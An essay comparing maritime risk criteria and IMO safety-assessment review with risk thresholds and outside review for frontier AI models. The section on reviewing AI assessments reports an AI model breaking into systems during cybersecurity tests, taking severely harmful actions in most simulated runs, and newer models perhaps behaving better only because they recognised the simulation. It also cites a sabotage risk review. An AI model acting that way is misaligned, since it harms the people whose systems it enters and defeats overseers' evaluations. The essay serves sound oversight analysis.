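The strictest and most lenient limits differ by a factor of 10,000, partly because the Dutch and Flemish lines have a slope of −2. On those lines, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. Regulators who choose such a slope often assume that the public dreads one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. But Spouge and Skjong cite British surveys from 2006 in which people did not want to give large accidents extra weight, after the researchers removed the influence of factors such as blame and lack of control.

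Scenario D is above every line in the table. It exceeds even the ferry line's limit for 10,000 deaths, which is once in 100,000 years, by a factor of 100 without further safeguards and 30 with both options. However, regulators drew these lines for particular ships and sites, and the Flemish and Hong Kong lines stop at 1,000 deaths.

One way to adjust for the model's reach is to decide how many industrial sites it should count as. A thousand sites, each at the British limit, would together cause an accident with 10,000 deaths once in 1,000 years, the same frequency as D. If the model is as useful as 1,000 such sites, it could be allowed the same risk. But the sites belong to many operators, have their own safety cases and would not all fail together, whereas one company controls the model, so a single bad decision can create the whole risk.

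Limits for each ship or model can also have perverse effects. Spouge and Skjong point out that a single limit for all ships is too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones. It could lead companies to replace one large ship with several small ones, which might increase the total risk. Similarly, an AI developer could divide its users among ten slightly different models. Each model would have about a tenth of the risk to compare with a fixed limit, although nobody would be any safer. A limit for AI should therefore cover all of a developer's models together.

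### Guideline or hard limit

Because of these difficulties, Spouge and colleagues recommend using the lines as guidelines. In their view, there are probably ways to reduce the risk for a ship above the upper line, but its position does not prove that the risk is unacceptable.

HSE is also more lenient in practice than the word "intolerable" suggests. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, states that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. In the short term, HSE expects operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. Larger improvements can wait until old equipment reaches the end of its useful life.

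Both positions make sense for activities that already exist, since a regulator cannot easily close a port or move a refinery. They are less convincing for an unreleased AI model, because the developer can still decide not to release it and doesn't have to wait decades to replace equipment. Also, a limit on catastrophic risk is useful only if crossing it can change the decision. If the developer only has to look for cost-effective safeguards when the limit is crossed, the limit adds nothing to step 4, where the analysts have just done that.

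Conversely, a hard limit could forbid something that would save more lives than it takes. Spouge and Skjong cite a theoretical analysis by Evans and Verlander (1997), which found that F-N limits tend to lead to more deaths than choosing the best measures by cost-benefit analysis alone, because the limits make people spend money on preventing rare disasters when the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere. This objection is serious where analysts know the frequencies well, but it is weaker for scenario D, because nobody can calculate the best choice from a frequency that could be wrong by a factor of 27.

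### Letting the limit rise with revenue

If the problem with borrowed criteria is that they ignore benefits, one remedy is to include the benefits. Norway proposed a way to do this to the IMO in 2000, in document MSC 72/16. Skjong and Eknes (2002), in *Societal risk and societal benefits*, describe the approach, in which the tolerable number of deaths rises with the economic value of the activity. Spouge and Skjong later updated the figures. Their calculation for a ferry with 1,000 passengers has four steps:

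1. **Choose a benchmark.** In 2012, airlines had about 0.73 deaths per $1 billion of passenger revenue.
2. **Multiply it by the ferry's revenue.** Tickets bring in about $50 million a year, so the benchmark is 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.0365 deaths per year.
3. **Spread these deaths over accidents of different sizes.** Adding up the frequencies on an F-N curve for every N gives the expected number of deaths. For a line F = C ÷ N that ends at 1,000 deaths, C must therefore be 0.0365 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000), or about 0.005.
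4. **Draw the limits.** The upper line is ten times higher, at 0.05 ÷ N, and the lower line ten times lower, at 0.0005 ÷ N.

Suppose the model in the illustrative release earns $10 billion a year. The benchmark is then 7.3 deaths per year. If the curve ends at 10,000 deaths, the upper line is about 7.5 ÷ N, which allows a frequency 750 times higher than the British line does. The limit for 10,000 deaths becomes once in about 1,340 years. Scenario D, with a frequency of once in 1,000 years, slightly exceeds that limit, and either of the two options would bring it below. If the model earned $14 billion, D would be tolerable with no further safeguards.

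For a whole industry, the allowance is larger still. Suppose AI companies together earn $1 trillion a year, and the curve has to extend to the death of all 8 billion people. The benchmark is then 730 deaths a year, and the upper line is about 312 ÷ N:

| Deaths in one event | Limit for the whole industry |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Once in 32 years |
| 1 million or more | Once in 3,200 years |
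| 8 billion | Once in 26 million years |

Nobody could show that an industry meets the last row, although its strictness may look reassuring. The first row would allow several disasters of scenario D's size in a lifetime. An industry exactly on the upper line would kill an average of 7,300 people a year.

Revenue is a questionable measure of benefit. If a company with no competitors doubles its prices and loses few customers, its revenue nearly doubles, and so does the number of deaths it is permitted, but the public gains nothing. A free model with no revenue would be permitted no deaths, however useful it was. The airline benchmark is also a poor match, because the people who die in plane crashes are mostly passengers who chose to fly, whereas most victims of an attack on a power grid would have had nothing to do with the model.

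The benchmark is unstable. In the original proposal it was 5.1 deaths per $1 billion, based on airline data from the early 1990s, which is seven times the later figure. By that standard, the illustrative model would need only about $2 billion in revenue for D to be tolerable. Annual airline deaths fluctuate so much that choosing 2013 or 2014 instead of 2012 would also have changed the result considerably.

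Skjong and Eknes note an obvious limitation for activities with high economic value and little labour in remote places, such as offshore oil production. Revenue there is large compared with the number of people at risk, so a limit based on revenue would allow a few workers to bear a great deal of risk. AI also earns a lot with few workers, though the people at risk are mainly the public. Skjong and Eknes add that an activity should normally meet several other criteria, including limits on individual risk and cost-effectiveness, so high revenue would not be enough to justify a release. But the illustrative model easily meets the limit on average individual risk, so that limit would do little to protect the public.

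A developer that used this method would at least have to tell the public how many deaths it considers acceptable in return for its revenue.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most AI developers don't set limits of this kind. Their frontier safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares these with *risk thresholds*, which directly define how much risk is too much. For example, a developer could cap how many percentage points its model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

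Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role.

We can try this on scenario D. In the event tree from step 2, its frequency is 20 serious attempts per model-year, times the share in which the model's help is decisive, times 0.01 × 0.1 for the remaining branches. Suppose the developer tolerates D once in 10,000 model-years:

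Permitted share = 0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.005

The model's help is allowed to be decisive in at most 1 in 200 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 600 realistic trials in which the help is never decisive, which would be expensive but conceivable. The British limit of once in a million years would lower the permitted share to 1 in 20,000 and require 60,000 trials. Testing may therefore be unable to verify a very strict risk threshold, and the developer would need other evidence, such as evidence that the utilities have strong defences.

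The calculation also shows why a capability threshold can become outdated even if the model stays the same. If attackers find a new technique that doubles their chance of getting past a utility's defences, the permitted share falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. A threshold that the developer set the year before would now allow twice the intended risk. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise capability thresholds because they often leave out external factors such as what attackers are doing.

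They also criticise developers for using different baselines. Some measure *marginal risk*, the increase in risk compared with what is already available. This is reasonable for deciding whether one model makes a difference, but it doesn't limit the total risk. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10), even though each increase was small.

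*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making any risk threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. "Unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack" would be too vague. The British limit is specific enough as a number, but evaluators could still disagree about whether D happens once in 100 or once in 10,000 model-years. The paper recommends starting with a few scenarios, because modelling every possible risk would be extremely hard.

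### What the EU code of practice requires

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign the code and whose models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks must explain in advance how they will decide whether each such risk is acceptable. For the four risks that the code names, including cyberattacks, they must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached.

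The developer must also justify its criteria and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and safeguards that may fail. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

This in effect forbids releasing a model whose risks are intolerable, which is the most important part of the upper ALARP line. But the code gives no figure for how much risk is intolerable. In the illustrative case, one developer could adopt the British line and withhold the model, while another could use the revenue method and release it. Each could give reasons for its choice, and the European Commission's AI Office would have to judge those reasons without a common limit.

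### Who decides

According to Spouge and Skjong, regulators in Britain and the United States dislike the term "risk acceptance" because it implies that the people at risk have agreed to the risk. Many prefer "tolerable". Who decides whether a risk is tolerable matters more than which word is used.

At the IMO, the member states decide what risk is tolerable. They aren't all neutral, since some earn money from registering ships, but they are also responsible for protecting sailors, passengers and coasts. In the illustrative release, the AI company commissions the analysis, chooses the risk limit and decides whether the model meets it, and the same company would earn the revenue from the release.

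In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies must then show that they meet the standard. For example, the US nuclear regulator requires operators to keep serious core damage below once in 10,000 reactor-years and large radioactive releases below once in a million. British nuclear operators have fewer fixed numerical limits, but must convince a regulator that the cost of further safety measures would be disproportionate to their benefit. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on companies governing themselves and on voluntary commitments.

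Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. A regulator could apply one limit to all developers and count their risks together, which no single company can do. It could still choose a bad limit, and it would depend on developers for much of its information.

An international limit would go further, since attackers can use a model from any country. In November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on states to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of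 AI at Center* (2026).

These plans would give governments better information about AI risks, and the independent checks could reduce developers' power to judge their own work. But the announced elements do not include a limit on tolerable risk. A G20 agreement would also normally be a political commitment, whereas amendments to SOLAS bind the states party to it.

Even with an agreed limit, governments would have to decide whether developers or regulators bear the burden of proof. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. If developers had to prove that a model was below the limit, as nuclear operators do for their plants, they might be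 unable to release the most powerful ones. Most releases would probably go ahead if regulators instead had to prove that a model was above it.

Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Until there is an agreement or a law, a British developer like the illustrative company would largely choose its own limit on tolerable risk.

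## Checking a finished assessment, and what happened to those at the IMO

Those who propose or oppose a rule may have paid for the FSA study that supports their position, so someone else should check the study before a committee relies on it.

### How the IMO reviews a study

The IMO's committees can send a finished study to the FSA Experts Group. Under Rev.2, nobody who took part in a study may review it. The people responsible for the study must name their experts and give reviewers access to the supporting documents, because otherwise the reviewers could do little more than check the arithmetic.

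The experts group sometimes reviews other work too. One IMO sub-committee had agreed on a procedure for ranking safety issues by risk, and IACS objected to the procedure's risk matrix and criteria. The safety committee asked the experts group to look at the procedure. IACS then submitted comments on the group's report, so the reviewers' own conclusions are open to challenge.

Reviewers work through a list that covers the scope, data, expertise, assumptions, models and cost-benefit results. Japan's *Report on FSA Study on Bulk Carrier Safety* (2002) is a good example of what they might find under each item:

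- **Scope.** Japan studied the most common design of bulk carrier and left human error for another paper. Its results therefore can't show whether better training would save more lives than thicker steel.
- **Data.** Japan counted 1,126 deaths from structural failure, flooding and shifting cargo between 1978 and August 2000. It attributed 785 of them to flooding after damage to the hull, mainly the ship's side. But 424 of these people died on ships where nobody knows which hold flooded.
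- **Expertise.** Fourteen experts scored the hazards by questionnaire, and an annex describes the research committee's members. The committee belonged to Japan's Shipbuilding Research Association, so a reviewer might ask how many members came from shipyards.
- **Assumptions.** Japan assumed that deaths fall in proportion to the number of ships lost, and admitted that this is not necessarily correct. A crew has more time to escape from a ship that floods slowly than from one that breaks in two.
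- **Models.** The experts gave their highest risk score to dents made in the hold during loading, yet the accident records contain no deaths from structural failure during loading. Both can be right, because a dented ship may sink months later, but a reviewer should ask how the analysts connected the two.
- **Cost-benefit results.** Japan counted lost cargo space as a cost of adding a second skin, which its team decided only after long discussion.

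Japan made this kind of check fairly easy by putting the annexes online and listing the study's limitations, including its coarse estimates of risk reduction.

### The case for a second skin

Bulk carriers carry loose cargo such as ore, coal or grain. In the usual design, a single layer of steel plating, stiffened by frames, separates the middle part of each hold from the sea. Corrosion weakens the frames, and the grabs that unload the cargo can damage them. If the side fails, water fills the hold and may break through to the next one, which can sink the ship. A second layer of plating inside the first protects the frames and keeps water out of the hold if the outer one fails.

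After many bulk carriers sank in the early 1990s, governments tightened the rules before anyone had carried out an FSA. Stricter surveys began in 1993. A new SOLAS chapter, XII, took effect in July 1999 and required large bulk carriers to be better able to survive a flooded hold.

In December 1998, before chapter XII took effect, the United Kingdom offered to organise an international FSA study of what else to do, and Japan announced one of its own. Several other studies followed, though not all dealt with double skins. IACS studied whether water could get in at the bow, Norway and a trade union confederation studied life-saving equipment, and South Korea submitted two trial studies on flooding.

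The British-led work supported the case for double skins. According to The Motorship's *Doubling up proves of benefit beyond safety*, a study the United Kingdom submitted in March found that damage to the ship's side was the main cause of recorded bulk carrier losses. In May 2002, the safety committee put double skins high on its preliminary list of recommendations, and in December it decided to make them mandatory for new bulk carriers over 150 metres long. MarineLink's *Double Side Skin for Bulkers Tanked* (2004) reports that people in the industry expected the rule to take effect in late 2006 or 2007.

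Japan had advised against such a rule in February 2002. For large new ships that already met chapter XII, it estimated that a second skin would cost $15.9 million per death averted, compared with $0.7 million for thicker frames to allow for corrosion. It recommended studying thicker frames and better corrosion control further.

For new ships under 150 metres, Japan estimated that a second skin would cost only $1.3 million per death averted. These ships were exempt from chapter XII and already had a higher risk, so a second skin would have prevented more deaths. The December 2002 rule did not apply to them. Even for these ships, Japan preferred thicker frames, which would cost $0.1 million per death averted.

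### The assumptions behind the answer

The Greek government objected to the studies in 2003. MarineLink mentions "a number of issues" without listing them, but Japan's figures show which assumptions can reverse the result.

One thing to check is which ships the assessment uses as its base case. A double skin would avert 0.147 deaths over the life of a large ship that did not meet chapter XII, but only 0.050 on one that did, because some of the ships that met it would stay afloat even if their sides failed. An analyst who used the older ships that did not meet the chapter as the base case would make double skins look almost three times as effective.

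Another is the lost cargo space. For an average ship in Japan's three larger size classes, the second skin costs about $384,000 to build and paint, and the lost cargo income adds about $341,000. Dividing these costs by the deaths averted gives four rough answers:

| Base case | Cost per death averted, with lost cargo income | Without lost cargo income |
|---|---|---|
| Ships that don't meet chapter XII | $4.9 million | $2.6 million |
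| Ships that meet chapter XII | $14.4 million | $7.6 million |

This simple calculation gives $14.4 million where Japan reported $15.9 million, which is close enough to compare the four cases. Only one of them passes the $3 million threshold that Norway had proposed in 2000. Two competent teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same accident records. The lower row is the right one for a new rule, because every large new ship had to meet chapter XII anyway. Whether to count lost cargo space is less obvious, but if a ship carries less on each voyage, someone has to pay for more voyages.

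The result also depends on what caused the unexplained sinkings. If the hatch covers, rather than the sides, failed on all the ships where nobody knows which hold flooded, the deaths that Japan attributed to hull damage would fall from 785 to 361, or from 70% of the total to 32%. A second skin would then save less than half as many lives, and even the best figure in the table would rise from $2.6 million to about $5.7 million.

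Japan did not believe that hatch cover failures explained the unexplained losses, because they had caused few of the accidents with clear evidence. This argument is weak because accidents with clear evidence are often those that left a ship to examine or survivors to question. Japan's own records include six sinkings after hatch covers came loose, which killed 200 people. If such accidents tend to leave no witnesses, they will be less common among the well-documented cases than among the unexplained ones.

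The choice of alternatives has an even larger effect. Thicker frames would avert 0.031 deaths on a large new ship, about three-fifths as many as a second skin, for roughly $21,000. The second skin would avert 0.020 more deaths for about $700,000 more, or around $36 million per additional death averted. A study that compared double skins only with doing nothing would not show this additional cost.

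### The vote of May 2004

Greece appointed a team from Strathclyde University to review the earlier studies and submitted the result to the safety committee's session in May 2004. IACS lists it as a comparative FSA of single-skin and double-skin bulk carriers.

Greece had interests of its own. The Motorship's *Are two hulls better than one?* describes a growing dispute between the authorities and some shipowners, "particularly the Greeks", over the requirement. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, also made a submission. After a vigorous debate, the chairman called a vote by show of cards. Thirty-two countries voted to delete the requirement, 22 voted to keep it, and 15 abstained, so the committee dropped it.

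Support for double skins came mainly from Western states and Japan, and opposition from states in the East and the Southern Hemisphere. Japan supported a rule its own study had advised against. FSA leaves decisions to governments, so Japan was free to do this, but the vote clearly depended on more than the calculations.

The Motorship's *Double side skin no longer mandated for bulk carriers* reports that most industry organisations were delighted. MarineLink's very similar account came from Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, so both reports may reflect the industry's view of the debate.

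Shipowners could still choose double skins, and IACS continued to work on common construction rules for them. The committee also used the studies for a narrower measure. In a resolution linked to the revised chapter XII, adopted at the next session, the IMO cites the FSA studies and supports a ban on *alternate hold loading* of heavy cargoes for fully loaded single-skin ships with weak sides. This practice leaves empty holds between full ones, which puts more strain on the hull. The ban addressed a known danger, since Japan had found that 70% of serious casualties occurred with heavy cargo on board. It also affected only ships with weak sides, whereas the double-skin rule would have applied to every large new ship.

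### Did the method fail?

There is a good case that FSA failed here. After years of work, governments had studies with conflicting recommendations. The committee adopted a major rule and abandoned it 17 months later. FSA was supposed to make this kind of decision less political, but the final decision came from a vote that split largely by region.

Defenders of formal safety assessment can reply that the process caught a possible mistake before any shipyard had to comply. Because the studies were open, Greece was able to have a university team examine them instead of only complaining about the cost. Without published numbers, governments might have copied the tanker double-hull rule, which is mainly meant to prevent oil spills.

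The defenders are right that openness helped. But a vote of 32 to 22 doesn't show which study was correct, and many delegations may have voted for the option that suited their shipowners or shipyards. Japan's figures are better evidence that the committee was right to drop the rule, at least if $3 million was a reasonable threshold.

The committee already had those figures when it adopted the rule, so openness alone was not enough. Somebody needed to recalculate the studies with the same base case and list of costs, and tell the delegations which differences remained. Greece eventually paid for a comparison, but it came after the decision, and Greece had a stake in the result. An independent group could have done the same work in 2002.

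### Have the studies made ships safer?

IACS says that FSA studies from the 2000s were instrumental in making bulk carriers safer. It says two follow-up papers, MSC 96/INF.6 by France and Germany and MSC 110/INF.15 by France and others, demonstrate that the recommendations reduced the risk as the studies had predicted. But IACS gives no loss figures from either paper, and a fall in losses alone would not show that FSA caused it.

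Bulk carriers have become safer. Psarros (2008), in *Operational Risk Management of Bulk Carriers*, describes a dramatic fall in the number of sinkings. But he credits the IMO's measures in general and notes that many were responses to serious accidents, which is the approach FSA was supposed to replace.

Japan compared the records from before and after the stricter surveys of 1993 and concluded that the surveys had worked. The improvement in the records came before any of the FSA studies, but Japan couldn't separate the effect of the surveys from that of two other changes in the same period, a safety management code for shipping companies and inspections of foreign ships in port.

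Many more changes followed in the 2000s. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Bulk carrier safety* (2010) lists standards for water detectors in holds and for protective coatings in ballast tanks and double-skin spaces, along with repeated amendments to the survey programme. It also lists IACS requirements for stronger fittings at the bow and for replacing worn side frames. The two IACS requirements resemble measures that the FSA studies had examined, so FSA may deserve some credit for them. But the classification societies that make up IACS regularly inspect corroded frames and might well have introduced the same rules without FSA.

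Japan's estimates suggest that the effect of FSA would be hard to see in the loss figures. For every 1,000 large new ships, chapter XII and stronger hatch covers together would avert about 140 deaths over the ships' lives. Thicker frames, the option Japan favoured, would then avert about 31 more. If a typical sinking kills 20 people, those 31 deaths amount to one or two sinkings in some 25 years. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, or produce one.

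Bulk carrier safety still had room for improvement when the studies appeared. The *Bulk Carriers Case Study* counts 72 very serious accidents between 1998 and 2003. Hull failure caused 21 of them, more than any other cause. Almost half of the hull failures in its table were very serious, compared with about one in eight groundings.

A better test of FSA would compare ships with similar cargoes, routes and ages that were built just before and just after a particular rule took effect. Port inspections and better management would affect both groups, so any remaining difference could more plausibly be due to the rule. Current evidence shows that the bulk carrier rules as a whole probably saved many lives, but not how many of those lives FSA saved.

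### Keeping the studies where people can find them

Old predictions were hard to find and check while the studies were scattered. IACS lists 16 documents from six sessions for the British-led bulk carrier study alone, and it warned that links to reports on outside websites could expire.

IACS asked the IMO to collect all formal safety assessment documents in one archive, so that analysts could learn from earlier work and reuse risk models that the experts group had already reviewed. In May 2026, delegations broadly supported the idea, and some added that an archive would help developing countries build their own expertise. The IMO secretariat had by then created the archive, and the safety committee concluded that this fulfilled the proposal. Users can write to the secretariat to have missing documents added.

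This is an easy improvement, but it came 33 years after the British proposal. Someone still has to compare the archived predictions with later accidents, and the IMO could make that easier by asking that each study state in advance which figures should change, by how much and by when.

### The same checklist for an AI model

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, in which they explain how likely they think the model is to cause serious harm, and why. The IMO's list works for these documents with hardly any changes.

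Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the 2026 test incidents, is a useful example because Anthropic published so much about what went wrong. The table compares those incident reports with what a reviewer at the IMO would want:

| Item | What Anthropic reported | What a reviewer would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Break-ins during cybersecurity tests, without the public version's filters | Could the model do the same in ordinary use? |
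| Data | Three cases in 141,006 runs, then a search of about 481 million records that covered a fourth | How did the search recognise an incident, and which records did it leave out? |
| Expertise | An investigation by the company that trained the model | Who carried it out, and had they helped to build the tests? |
| Assumptions | Newer models may have behaved better only because they recognised the simulation | How do the results change as the simulation becomes more realistic? |
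| Models | Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in roughly 80% of simulated runs | How often do such situations arise, and how much damage follows? |
| Cost-benefit results | About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work before the incidents came to light | How much risk did this remove, and would another measure have removed more? |

Anthropic did well on data and assumptions. It gave the number of runs, corrected its first count and warned readers not to trust the newer models' better results too much. An outsider with access to the list of records could have found the batch that the first search missed.

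The last two rows are weaker, partly because an incident report has a different purpose from a risk assessment. Nobody expects an accident investigator to calculate a cost per death averted. But Ziosi and colleagues found a similar gap in the frontier safety frameworks. A reviewer can check an 80% failure rate in a simulation but can't work out from it how many real attacks to expect.

### Who reviews AI assessments

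People inside the company, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, do much of the review. They can see confidential material and act quickly. They would not count as independent at the IMO, because they work for the organisation whose assessment they are judging.

Governments provide some outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, ran its own test of Mythos 5, which is more than the IMO's experts can do, since they review documents and don't test ships. But testing a model is different from reviewing the developer's assessment of it, so a tester may find a dangerous ability and never learn that the developer assumed it would be rare.

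At least one review has been closer to the IMO's kind. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic chose to ask for this review, whereas at the IMO a committee decides which studies go to the experts group. A developer that picks its own reviewers can also avoid those most likely to disagree.

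It would help if a regulator or another outside body chose the reviewers, even if the developer paid them. The reviewers should have the right to publish their conclusions, and the developer shouldn't be able to punish criticism by withdrawing access to its next model. The company that built the faulty cybersecurity tests with Anthropic could supply information about them, but under the IMO's rule it could not review the investigation.

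Speed is a harder problem. The argument over double skins took 17 months, and a developer may replace its model more than once in that time. Assessing a whole class of models would help, because reviewers could do most of their work in advance. But if a model exceeded the limits of its class, the developer would have to wait for a new review or release the model without one.

### What a developer may keep secret

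Like shipping companies, AI developers want to keep data from competitors, but some of their information would also help attackers. They have good reason not to publish working attack code, unpatched software flaws, the exact requests that get past a filter, or how they protect their models' weights. They should also keep customers' private data out of their reports.

A developer can publish its reasoning while withholding details that would help criminals. In the illustrative release, it could publish all four numbers behind scenario D, the attack on essential services: 20 serious attempts, and probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1. It would withhold the names of the utilities that failed the break-in tests and the methods that worked against them. A reader who thinks that defences fail three times as often can replace 0.01 with 0.03. Scenario D then happens 0.003 times per model-year, or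 about once in 333 model-years. Because this is more often than once in 700 model-years, the best choice changes from misuse filters alone to filters with verified-user access, so the reader has found a serious weakness in the recommendation without seeing the withheld details.

Independent reviewers should also see the withheld material and say publicly whether it supports the published numbers. If the developer says only that "internal evidence" justifies 0.01, nobody outside the company can tell whether that number was estimated carefully or chosen for convenience.

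### Signs that an assessment was built to fit its conclusion

Each of these can be an honest mistake, but several together should make a reader suspicious:

- **An outdated base case.** The favoured option gets credit for risk that earlier measures have already removed.
- **Uneven accounting.** Extra benefits appear for one option only, which is an easy way to manipulate NCAF, or extra costs appear only for its rivals.
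- **No cheap alternative.** The analysts compare an expensive measure with doing nothing, though a simpler one would achieve most of the same effect.
- **Unclear cases that all count the same way.** Every unexplained accident supports the proposed rule, or every ambiguous test result counts as safe.
- **A late threshold.** The developer or government chooses the limit on cost or risk after it has seen the results.
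- **One number without a range.** A small change in a single uncertain input would reverse the recommendation, and the report doesn't mention it.
- **Agreement without reasons.** The experts all gave similar scores, but nobody recorded why or whether anyone objected.
- **Evidence that only the sponsor can see.** Outsiders get the conclusion, and the people who checked the rest all work for the organisation that wanted it.
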